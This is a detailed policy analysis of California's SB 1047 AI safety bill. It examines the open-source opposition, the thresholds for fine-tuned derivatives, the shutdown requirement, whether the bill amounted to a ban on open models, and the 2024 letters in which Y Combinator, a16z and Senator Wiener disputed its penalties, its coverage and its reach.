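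Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking Stoica had helped create. With the race that close, Chinese developers might have taken the lead whether or not California passed a law, so the prediction would have been hard to check even if Newsom had signed.

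Chamber of Progress quoted researchers on its campaign page, including Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI groups fast.ai and Answer.AI. Howard warned of "undue burdens on AI development" that could cause California to lose its leading position.

Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students across the University of California signed a statement opposing the bill. Some signatories repeated Li's claim about the shutdown switch, which Lovely called unsupported. On 9 August, two days after publicising Li's article, the California Chamber of Commerce publicised the statement alongside Lofgren's letter (CalChamber 2024). Academics making the open-source case helped business groups a good deal, because legislators would expect a trade association to oppose regulation anyway.

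### Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

The three open-source organisations that wrote to Wiener on 8 August were more conciliatory. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs the main site where people share them. In their joint letter (Mozilla 2024), they praised CalCompute and thanked Wiener's staff for talking to them. They shared the aim of responsible development but wanted "significant changes" to the bill's basic structure.

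They asked for four things:

- **A clearer standard.** The legislature should define "reasonable assurance" with help from open-source developers, academics and businesses. The existing wording said that it did not mean certainty, but not what it did mean.
- **Duties that developers can meet.** Developers should not have to identify tests that would rule out critical harm from modified versions of their models. The maker of a word processor, they wrote, can't give assurance that nobody will type a ransom note with it.
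- **Limits on the Frontier Model Division.** The law should make it update the thresholds regularly, in consultation with outsiders, and relax the rules for models that proved harmless.
- **A wider definition of open source.** Many developers publish weights with some legal or technical restrictions on use, and the bill's definition left them out.

The letter's concern about thresholds was partly misplaced. It warned that start-ups and universities would soon pass the computing threshold, but to be covered they would also have had to spend $100 million, a figure the Division could not change. Its request to define "reasonable assurance" was more useful, because developers with very different views of the bill had found the phrase unclear. Eleven days later, amendments removed the Division from the bill and replaced the phrase with "reasonable care".

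Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had made a similar argument to Goldman in July. He said that making developers more accountable was consistent with his company's past positions, but that the bill's drafting reflected a misunderstanding of who trains models. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train them, and their work helps regulators understand the technology. Few such groups could spend $100 million on computing, though a government-funded project might.

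### Open-source advocates who supported the bill

Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who founded the free-licensing organisation Creative Commons, supported SB 1047. On 7 August he signed a letter with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) calling the bill a "reasonable first step". At the end of the month, his *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) answered the open-source objections. Programmers who give software away normally use a licence to disclaim liability for damage. Lessig thought this sensible for ordinary economic losses, but saw no good reason to extend it to mass casualties, where everyone else has to take reasonable care. He compared the shutdown capability to a circuit breaker in an electrical grid, which nobody thinks discourages companies from making electrical goods. He argued that businesses might even prefer a model that can be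 shut down, since they could be liable themselves for building on a dangerous product.

The circuit breaker comparison works for a model that the developer runs. The developer can't switch off a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded, so the commercial benefit Lessig described would mostly go to customers of closed models.

The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* came from researchers, many of whom worked with open-weight models as well as closed ones. It pointed out that developers already had a duty of care under existing law, and that makers of food, medicines and buildings often have to test them before sale. Unlike those products, a general-purpose model has no known purpose to test against, but SB 1047 asked developers to test for a short list of catastrophes, which is a much smaller job than testing for every misuse.

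Others were more hesitant. In GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”*, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said AI was changing so fast that it was hard to know whether the regulation would age well.

### Start-ups against Big Tech

Both a16z and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies against a law that would help the market leaders. Transformer checked this against the record and found that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against it directly or members of trade groups that were. (Members don't always agree with everything their trade group does, as Transformer acknowledged.) The companies that took a public position had done so by mid-August, as Transformer, The Markup and Lovely reported:

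| Company | Position by mid-August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google | Opposed unless amended; wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places for AI |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" with the Assembly Judiciary Committee; criticised the bill by letter |
| IBM | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Wrote to lawmakers; a lobbyist said it was neutral but preferred a national law |
| OpenAI | No public position until 14 August, then opposed, saying that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks |
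| Anthropic | Would support the bill if lawmakers amended it extensively |

The campaigners answered that big companies could still come out ahead. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", because large firms have lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions and small ones don't. A company can dislike a rule that hurts its rivals more. But the bill would have applied to those rivals only if they spent over $100 million on training a model, and a start-up with that much money could probably afford safety tests. Everyone smaller faced the danger Meta described in its letter, that large companies would stop giving models away, so the start-ups and Meta were allies on that point.

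The investors also had money on both sides of the supposed divide between start-ups and large technology companies. Both a16z and Y Combinator held stakes in OpenAI, and a16z had a stake in Meta, where its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board. Neither Transformer nor Lovely gives a figure for lobbying spending, so these holdings are the clearest financial evidence in their accounts. The firms had more than small start-ups to protect, though a16z's start-up investments also gave it a real interest in open models.

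Opponents made similar points about the supporters. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of groups backing the bill as "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on existential risks from AI. The Center for AI Safety, whose action fund co-sponsored the bill, received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to that movement. The Center also commissioned the poll in which 77% of likely voters supported SB 1047, a figure supporters quoted all summer. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center, said venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill regardless of its contents.

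The campaign had little effect on legislators at first. The Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees passed the bill with only one opposing vote between them. Korte and Gardiner thought Newsom might be more receptive, since he had warned in May that California could put itself in a "perilous position" by over-regulating. Meta and Google sent their objections to his administration in June. By late July, insiders were telling Understanding AI that the bill had a good chance in the Assembly and that the opponents' best hope was a veto.

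## How the bill treated copies and fine-tunes of a released model

SB 1047's definitions of a covered model, a derivative and a developer determined whether developers would have been responsible for changes other people made to their released models. The legislature rewrote all three definitions between June and September 2024.

### When a fine-tune became someone else's model

Fine-tuning can adjust a model slightly or transform it. If the change is large enough, it makes more sense to hold the fine-tuner responsible than the company that trained the original, so a law about developers needs a threshold for when responsibility shifts. The bill's February text had no such threshold and left nearly all responsibility with the original developer.

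The California Legislature's text of 5 June set the first threshold. A model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the operations used to train the original no longer counted as a "derivative" of it. Fine-tuners couldn't apply this rule without knowing how much computing the original had taken, so another clause required the original developer to tell them. A fine-tuned model above the threshold was covered only if it met the ordinary test of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and the definition left unclear whether the original training counted towards that total. If it didn't count, the first developer could stop being responsible for a model without anyone else becoming responsible for it.

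The bill also had a loophole, because it exempted derivatives from most of its duties and counted any copy as a derivative, whoever held it. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis pointed out that a company could train a model, copy it onto different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt.

The committee replaced these rules, and Wiener accepted its amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to the CalMatters transcript. The new threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, regardless of the original model's size. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing became the developer of a new covered model. The original developer remained responsible for copies fine-tuned with less, which the bill called "covered model derivatives", and for exact copies, copies modified in other ways and copies combined with other software. The July amendments kept the threshold,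 judging by the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary of that version, *California Dreamin* (2024).

The committee's staff doubted that the threshold was in the right place. It made the original developer responsible for copies modified using up to nearly a third of the computing used to train the original, and the staff's analysis said it was "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked specifications, which the staff warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read). OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less text. A fine-tune could therefore matter a great deal while staying far below the threshold. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the operations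 thresholds from 2027 as evidence came in.

In August Wiener added a cost test. A fine-tune now produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and also cost more than $10 million, at average cloud prices on the day it began. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, that no government agency could alter the $10 million figure, so smaller runs would never create obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gave the same assurance, allowing for inflation.

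Calvin also said that if several people fine-tuned a model in turn, each would have duties only if they had done the whole threshold amount themselves, because people who download a model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. He expected the common law to stop people from splitting up a large run to avoid the rule.

| Version (2024) | A fine-tuned copy stayed a derivative | A fine-tune made a new covered model |
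|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Up to 25% of the original training operations | Unclear; no separate rule for fine-tunes |
| 20 June | Up to 3 × 10^25 operations | From 3 × 10^25 operations |
| 3 July | As on 20 June | As on 20 June |
| 22 August and 3 September | Up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but the enrolled text also required a cost above $10 million | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeded $10 million |

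Open developers had differing interests in where the threshold was set. Many people in the open community only fine-tune models, so a high threshold suited them. But when a fine-tuner had no duties, only the company that had published the weights did. A lower threshold would have shifted some duties from Meta to start-ups building on its Llama models.

The rule did not cover government bodies, because a developer had to be a "person". Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) quotes the bill as defining that term to include companies, associations and any other nongovernmental organisation. A state agency could have done the same fine-tuning without becoming a developer.

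### One released model, four users

Suppose that computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. This is an illustrative price, but it makes the thresholds easy to convert: 10^26 operations cost $100 million and 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million. A company spends $200 million on computing to train a model. That buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model is covered. The company publishes the weights, and four others download them:

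- A group of hobbyists fine-tunes the model for $50,000, or 5 × 10^22 operations.
- A start-up fine-tunes it for $20 million, or 2 × 10^25 operations.
- A larger firm fine-tunes it for $35 million, or 3.5 × 10^25 operations.
- A software company builds the model, unchanged, into its product.

Under the enrolled version, the original company had to do all its testing before anyone downloaded the weights. Since it couldn't know who would download them, it had to consider fine-tuning, added tools and integration with other software all at once.

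| What the downloader did | Developer under the bill | Testing the downloader owed before releasing its version | Whom the Attorney General could sue after a critical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for $50,000 | Original company | None | Original company, if it had broken a duty |
| Fine-tuned for $20 million | Original company | None | Original company, if it had broken a duty |
| Fine-tuned for $35 million | The firm that fine-tuned | All the tests a covered model required | That firm, and possibly the original company |
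| Built it into software | Original company | None | Original company, if it had broken a duty and its model had contributed materially |

Suppose that terrorists used the hobbyists' version to help design a weapon. To win a case against the original company, the Attorney General would have had to show that the company had violated one of its duties and that its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The company would have had a good defence if it had let experts fine-tune the model, tested it rigorously and found no ability useful for designing such a weapon, but not if it had only checked whether the model refused dangerous requests. The hobbyists would have had no liability under SB 1047, whatever they intended, but prosecutors and victims could still have pursued them under other laws, which the bill left in place.

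The start-up that spent $20 million also had no duties. It passed the $10 million floor, but its run fell short of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the bill's duties applied only to those who met both thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* correctly said that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill did not apply to people who used less than $10 million of their own computing for fine-tuning. But spending more than that didn't by itself make anyone a developer.

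The start-up's case best supports Meta's complaint. With a tenth of the original budget, the start-up might have retrained the model on a specialist subject such as virology and given it abilities the original lacked. Only the original developer would have had a duty to test, and it would never have seen the retrained model. It would have had to take reasonable care to foresee such a project, but $20 million buys much more fine-tuning than outside experts usually do in pre-release tests.

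The firm that spent $35 million on fine-tuning was a developer, with the same duties as a company that had trained a covered model from scratch. The committee's staff described responsibility as switching to the fine-tuner at this point. But the Legislature's enrolled text also required the original company's protocol to address the possibility that someone would use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. The Attorney General could therefore have argued that the original company should have foreseen the $35 million run.

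The bill left the new developer's maximum penalty unclear. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train "the covered model". For the new developer, this was $3.5 million if it covered only the fine-tuning, or $23.5 million if it included the original training. The original company's maximum was $20 million.

A company that combined a copy of a released model with other software would have made a derivative, whatever the cost. The model's original developer would not have been responsible for harm that the software could have done just as well without the model. If a hacking program used the model only to write its help pages, the model would not have contributed materially to an attack. If the program used the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid, the original developer would have needed to show that it had tested the model with such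 tools attached.

Some of these answers depend on the version of the bill. Under the 5 June version, the $35 million fine-tune would still have been a derivative, because the threshold was 25% of the original training compute, or 5 × 10^25 operations, which cost $50 million. Under the August version, Calvin's rule about doing the whole amount oneself would have mattered if a second start-up had spent another $15 million fine-tuning the $20 million version. The model would then have had as much fine-tuning as the $35 million version, but neither start-up would have been a developer.

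### The missing cheap fine-tunes

It is less certain that the original company answered for the $50,000 fine-tune than for the others. The enrolled definition of "covered model derivative" listed four kinds of copy:

- an unmodified copy;
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

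Read literally, the bill put the hobbyists' version in none of these categories, because they had modified the model by fine-tuning it and had spent too little doing so. At $1 per 10^18 operations, only fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million would have counted.

The $10 million condition in the definition of a derivative looks like a drafting slip. The fine-tuning clause that the committee proposed in June had no cost condition, so every fine-tune up to the computing threshold was a derivative. The August amendments needed the $10 million test to decide who was a new developer, and the drafters probably copied the same words into the definition of a derivative. The result is hard to defend as policy, because people usually strip a model's safeguards with cheap fine-tunes, which the condition excludes. The clause would also cover no fine-tunes at all once computing cost less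 than about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, because 3 × 10^25 operations, the most a fine-tuned derivative could use, would then cost less than $10 million.

Calvin's overview also suggests that nobody intended the gap. He presented the $10 million floor as relief for people who fine-tune models, and did not mention relief for the original developer. He said that when a bad actor modifies a safe model to make it dangerous, the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm. He did not suggest that the developer's liability depended on how much the modification cost.

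Published summaries of the bill disagree about what counts as a derivative. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, which would include the hobbyists' work. JD Supra's overview for developers, *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, describes it as an unmodified copy or one with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, which would exclude every fine-tune, including the $20 million one. Pillsbury, a law firm, correctly gave both conditions for a fine-tune to become a covered model, but that is a separate question. Because the bill never became law, no court had to choose between its literal reading and its obvious purpose.

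The literal reading would probably not have helped open developers much. The bill's definition of "post-training modification" had no minimum cost, so the protocol still had to address $50,000 fine-tunes. Critical harm also included harm that the covered model had materially enabled, and the Attorney General could have argued that the original model enabled whatever the hobbyists' version did, since they had built on it. The company might have escaped the duty to make the hobbyists' version's actions traceable, and perhaps part of the duty to safeguard against them. But it could have lost that relief if someone put the hobbyists' version into an app, which arguably made it a derivative again as a copy combined with other software.

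### The "kill switch"

The shutdown rule alarmed open developers more than almost anything else in the bill, and for the first few months they had good reason to worry, because the February definition covered copies held by any "person". The 5 June text narrowed this to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, including machines provided remotely by agreement.

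The largest open models generally need a data centre, so many of the people running them would have been using a cluster operator's machines. The 5 June text made an exception for models accessed through a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor negotiated separately. Open licences normally fit this description, because anyone who accepts the standard terms gets the same rights. The exception was probably meant for them, but few readers would have guessed that from the wording. The committee's staff quoted the Chamber of Commerce, which called such exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

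The June committee amendments redefined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model's training, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model instead of into the model itself. In its analysis, the committee told the open-source community to "rest easy", since the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. In the committee's draft, the words about control applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model". This made little practical difference, because an unmodified copy on somebody else's computer was itself a derivative that the developer did not control. The enrolled version applied the words to both.

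Opponents such as Fei-Fei Li were still warning about the kill switch in August, and some of the confusion may have come from summaries of the bill. Even after it passed, the legal blog Inside Global Tech listed the ability to shut down "each covered model" among the requirements before training, without mentioning there that this applied only to models the developer controlled.

If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the bill required the cluster operator to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. This could have affected a large company that ran an open model in a rented data centre, though a cloud provider can already turn off its own machines. The 5 June text expressly let courts order a full shutdown of a model, or the deletion of its weights, in some circumstances. The August amendments removed both from the list of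 remedies, according to Calvin, but left ordinary injunctions available. An injunction against the developer could not have recalled weights that other people already had.

The narrower rule had a drawback for the bill's supporters. A company that published its weights could easily meet the shutdown duty by making sure it could stop its own copies, but in an emergency other people's copies would keep running. For an open model, nearly all the protection had to come from the decision about whether to release it.

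### Was it a ban on open models?

The dispute over whether the bill would ban open models was about future models. Dean Ball wrote in February that it would effectively outlaw new open-source models, and the coalition letter of early summer predicted that open models would gradually be phased out. The bill would not have covered any open model that existed in mid-2024, since even Llama 3.1 fell well short of the main threshold. Spending $35 million on fine-tuning Llama 3.1 would not have made it a covered model either, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that started out covered.

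The enrolled text did not prohibit publishing weights. It barred the release of a model, open or closed, only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The committee's June draft had said "can cause or enable", and Foley & Lardner described the July text in the same terms. The change mattered because a general-purpose model *can* contribute to almost anything. The enrolled version also dropped the earlier wording about users who "remove or bypass" safeguards.

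But some duties still extended to copies in other people's hands. The enrolled text limited the cybersecurity, shutdown and incident-reporting duties to derivatives that the developer controlled. That limit did not apply to the duties to test derivatives and take reasonable care to put safeguards on them, or to the ban on release. A developer of an open model therefore had to consider what reasonable care meant when anyone could remove the model's safeguards.

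Calvin described reasonable care as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. This standard is easiest to apply when tests find nothing alarming. If experts remove a model's refusals, fine-tune it on relevant material, and still get no real help with weapons or cyberattacks, it hardly matters that users can remove the safeguards, and the company can release the model. The bill allowed this approach because developers had to take safeguards into account in testing only "as appropriate", and counting a safeguard that any user could delete would rarely be appropriate. Supporters could reasonably hope that many models would pass. The committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and thought that models ten times larger might be completely harmless.

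If the tests showed that a modified copy would substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the company could not lawfully have published the weights, as supporters of the bill intended. A closed developer with the same model might have been able to sell access to it by relying on filters, monitoring and the ability to cut off users.

Opponents had their best argument where tests showed that a modified copy gave modest help, or were not good enough to show anything clearly. An open developer could have kept dangerous material out of the training data, brought in more specialists or tested for longer, but none of these would have let it stop a user after something went wrong. The bill would have allowed a judge comparing it with closed developers either to accept publishing as a legitimate choice and ask only whether the company had tested well, or to decide that a reasonable company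 in its position would have kept the model behind an API.

The rule against release added a further doubt, because it applied if an unreasonable risk existed and did not mention reasonable care. If a company had tested carefully, missed a danger and published the weights, the Attorney General might still have argued that it had broken the rule. The supporters' summary, however, defined an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which suggests judging the risk by what people could have known at the time. Many courts would probably have agreed, but a company's lawyers would have had to advise it before any court had ruled.

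Calling the enrolled bill a "de facto ban" is too strong, although the phrase was a fair warning about parts of the February text. In practice, a company would have had to believe that its model was acceptably safe without safeguards before publishing the weights, whereas a closed developer could rely on safeguards it controlled. That is a disadvantage for open models, and it follows from how they work. Supporters could point out that a malicious user would have the model without its safeguards, so that was the right version to test. Opponents could reply that nobody knew how to prove a model safe against every modification up to $30 million of fine-tuning, and that companies would hold back models that were in fact harmless.

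Publishing a model would also have left a company with paperwork that it could not easily end. The enrolled text required annual statements for as long as a covered model remained in commercial or public use. A closed developer could have withdrawn an old model and stopped filing, but nobody can take published weights out of use. The bill set no end date for the yearly audits, and it required the developer to keep its protocol and test records for as long as it made the model available, plus five years. A company that could spend $100 million on training could have afforded this, but it might have been auditing a model long after it had stopped using it.

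## July and August 2024: disputed claims about jail, startups and new liability

Y Combinator, Scott Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in three letters over six weeks about what SB 1047 would do. Y Combinator's letter of 21 June contained most of the legal claims that opponents repeated that summer. Wiener (2024) answered both firms point by point on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. a16z (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

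The letters were about different versions of the bill. Y Combinator and Wiener wrote about the 20 June version. Amendments rewrote the bill's enforcement section two days after Wiener's letter, so a16z wrote about the 3 July version.

Wiener complained that he had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023 and was still waiting for detailed proposals from either Y Combinator or a16z. The August letter from a16z raised seven objections, plus some constitutional ones, and offered no replacement wording. In mid-July Wiener told Fortune that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

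### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic. The claim rested on a requirement that developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill. They had to submit this certification to the planned Frontier Model Division within 30 days of first releasing a covered model and every year after that. The annual certificate, signed by a senior officer, had to describe the critical harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable" and assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

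Wiener called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false". He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model would not count. He was right, since an officer who had never thought of a particular misuse could leave it out of the certificate without lying.

a16z conceded most of this in its reply. It argued that the correct legal standard was "willfulness", which it defined as willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question. Y Combinator's claim still fails under that standard, because nobody can know about a misuse they failed to anticipate.

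The firm had a better argument about what officers would have to swear to. It said they would have to judge which risks to include and how to describe them, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote disaster. Their lawyers would tell them to list everything, making the certificates less informative. As evidence, a16z cited research on financial reporting that found analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume.

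A prosecution of that kind was unlikely, since the bill covered only harms that a model might "reasonably" cause. The certificate also had to list what the officer had reviewed, what tests the company had run and which outside experts it had relied on, so an honest signer would have had a record of good faith. An officer who swore to something that nobody had checked would have been in much more danger. But companies also fear investigations that end without a conviction, so they would probably have written long, heavily hedged certificates.

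However, the firm wrongly complained that developers would have to certify risks "even before those products are made commercially available". Under the July text, the first certificate was due after release. The duty to certify a model before training it had been part of the limited duty exemption, which was gone from the bill by 20 June.

In June, a16z had described the clause more accurately than Y Combinator, writing that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities could land a developer in jail. The alarm also had some official basis. The Legislature's digest noted that the bill expanded the crime of perjury, and From the New World, which campaigned against the bill, quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars to counties for increased incarceration costs". But the crime was still lying to the state. On 15 August, according to Tech Policy Press,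 amendments replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones.

### Whether start-ups were covered

Wiener wrote repeatedly that the bill did not apply to start-ups, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill had no exemption for start-ups, but Wiener expected them not to reach that threshold. On 19 July, the law firm Orrick (2024) described the bill as aimed at companies training "the most powerful and well-funded" models, which is a fair summary of who it would have affected at first.

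The $100 million figure was also incomplete, because until August the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations had no minimum cost attached. Wiener knew this, because he mentioned developers who "use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model" in the same letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) was similarly inconsistent. Its staff wrote that the requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million", but then described the fine-tuning rule without giving a minimum cost.

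a16z noticed the omission but then misread the rule itself. To show how many models the law would soon reach, it compared the 3 × 10^25 threshold with the total computing used to train existing models. The firm wrote that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the threshold, that GPT-4 probably did too, and that no model had done so 16 months earlier. It predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year.

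This comparison was wrong because the fine-tuning threshold counted only computing spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10^25 operations went into its original training, for which the threshold was 10^26. As far as anyone outside the companies knew, no models were covered in August 2024. The firm also noted that the number of models trained with more than 10^23 operations had risen from fewer than ten in 2021 to more than forty in 2023, but that cutoff was a thousandth of the bill's main threshold.

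The letter could have made a better argument from an estimate it cited, that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. If Meta kept up with that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months and reach about 1.6 × 10^26 after a year. The bill might therefore soon cover open-weight models. This would not show that it would cover start-ups, because the successor would also have to cost more than $100 million.

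The firm called the $100 million test "largely meaningless" because many start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that to pay for training. But the test measured the cost of the computing used to train one model, at average cloud prices. A company that raises $150 million also has to pay for staff, data, failed experiments and other models. A start-up that spent over $100 million training one large model could have been covered, and Wiener was wrong to rule that out. It is hard to believe that such a company could not afford legal advice. a16z claimed that even well-funded AI start-ups have little left over for lawyers, citing an article about how OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year.

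The firm also cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It thought the bill would therefore, as "a virtual certainty", soon cover many start-ups, and compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls on supercomputers that would now apply to a smartphone. For models trained from scratch, cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because it brings training costs below the bill's $100 million threshold.

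However, a16z had a point about fine-tuning that it did not spell out. If the price of computing fell to 10 cents per 10^18 operations, a fine-tune at the threshold would cost only $3 million, and a start-up that paid for one would take on all the duties of a developer. Wiener fixed this problem in August by adding a $10 million minimum.

From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could also have changed the operations thresholds, a power that a16z claimed had no "guardrails" in the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Division would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models posing the greatest risk. But until August the bill set no minimum cost, so the Division could have set a fine-tuning threshold that small companies would reach.

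The broadest claim in a16z's letter was that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm based this on the definition of a covered model derivative, which set no minimum size for a modification. But the bill placed its duties on developers, and under the 3 July text a start-up did not become a developer by making a small change to a covered model. The original developer remained responsible, so the definition the firm complained about protected start-ups building on open models.

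### New liability

Y Combinator thought that developers should not be responsible for misuse at all. In a letter quoted by the blog Geek News Central (2024), it complained of a standard of liability that "no other product in the world suffers from". Wiener replied that people harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. He described the bill's liability as much narrower. Only the Attorney General could sue, he wrote, and "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate its model or reduce catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

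The text of SB 1047 in print on 1 July allowed the Attorney General to sue anyone who was "violating this chapter", and a court could impose a civil penalty even if the violation had hurt nobody. An order to delete a model did require harm or an imminent risk to public safety, but one injury or theft would have been enough. Two weeks earlier, the privacy committee's analysis had listed the civil penalty separately from the remedies that depended on harm. The July rewrite kept this distinction.

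| Remedy | Text of 20 June | Text of 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | No harm needed; only for violations from 2026 | The same |
| Injunction, or order to delete the model | Only after death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or for an imminent risk to the public; no deletion for violations before 2026 | The same kinds of harm or risk; the limit expressly included shutdown orders |
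| Damages | Only for violations from July 2025 | No starting date |

If a company had spent $100 million on computing for a model in 2026 and submitted its compliance certificate a month late, the Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million under either text. A court might well have awarded far less, but it would not have needed to find any harm. Some of the duties had little to do with catastrophes. Developers that sold access to a covered model would have had to publish a uniform price schedule, and breaking that rule would also have been a violation.

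Wiener's description fit the enrolled version better, because by then the main penalties required harm or an imminent risk to public safety, though the harm did not have to be catastrophic.

In its reply, a16z listed the penalties but did not point out that they could apply even when no harm had occurred. It argued instead that existing tort law barely applies to software, because developers usually have contracts with their users, and courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely economic losses that a contract governs. This was a weak answer because the bill was mainly about deaths and large-scale destruction, and someone killed by a bioweapon has no contract with the company whose model helped design it.

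Wiener's point about existing law was better, but a victim who could sue would not necessarily win. A victim suing over an open model would have had to persuade a court that the company should have foreseen that a criminal would use a copy someone else had altered. Courts had little experience of such cases, so it was hard to say how much liability already existed.

The firm had a stronger case when it listed what developers would have to do before any harm occurred. They would need cybersecurity protections, a written protocol with detailed tests, annual reviews and, from 2028, annual independent audits. After someone gets hurt, tort law may penalise a company that skipped sensible precautions, but it doesn't usually require the company to file a safety plan with the state. The firm also pointed out that the industry had no standard tests for auditors to apply. It warned that competitors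 or criminals might obtain the filings through public records requests, because the bill did not protect confidential information in them.

Wiener's own letter supports a16z's claim that the liability was new. He wrote that large AI companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models, and that the bill would make safety requirements law instead of voluntary commitments. A company that failed to meet them would then have risked a lawsuit from the Attorney General, not just embarrassment. The July text also stated that its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, so any liability it created would have added to existing liability. Wiener could fairly say that most start-ups would face nothing new, but developers of covered models would have faced new liability.

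In its list of remedies, a16z warned that start-ups might suddenly lose access to a model "if the AG orders the developer to shut down". Only a court could have issued such an order, and only for a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Start-ups using a closed model through an API had reason to worry about losing access, but an order would not have cut off those running downloaded weights.

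The firm also thought the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. But those laws apply to attackers, whom prosecutors may not be able to reach, and do not require anyone to test a model before publishing it.

### Leaving California

Y Combinator wrote that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", and that this would give companies a strong incentive to leave the state. Wiener called the claim inaccurate. He wrote that the bill, like the state's data privacy laws, applied to any developer "doing business in California", wherever it had its headquarters. To avoid the bill, a company would have to give up customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

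But the phrase "doing business in California" did not appear in the bill's definitions or in its list of developers' duties. The privacy law that Wiener used as a comparison does contain that condition. SB 1047 defined a developer as a person who trained a covered model or did enough fine-tuning on one, without mentioning where. a16z was right that the bill required no connection with California.

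Read literally, the bill therefore covered developers everywhere, which makes Y Combinator's claim look even worse than Wiener said. Courts usually presume, however, that a state's laws apply only within its territory, and a16z concluded from this that a developer could avoid the bill by leaving California. But a company that moved to Texas and kept selling access to Californians would still be acting in California, and a court could have applied the bill to those sales.

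The firm also argued that the bill violated the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with one another. This is in tension with its argument about moving out, because the bill would burden interstate trade less if it did not apply to out-of-state companies. The firm relied on opinions in the 2023 Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* for the principle that courts may weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits. California won that case, which was about its rules for pork sold in the state, including pork from pigs raised elsewhere.

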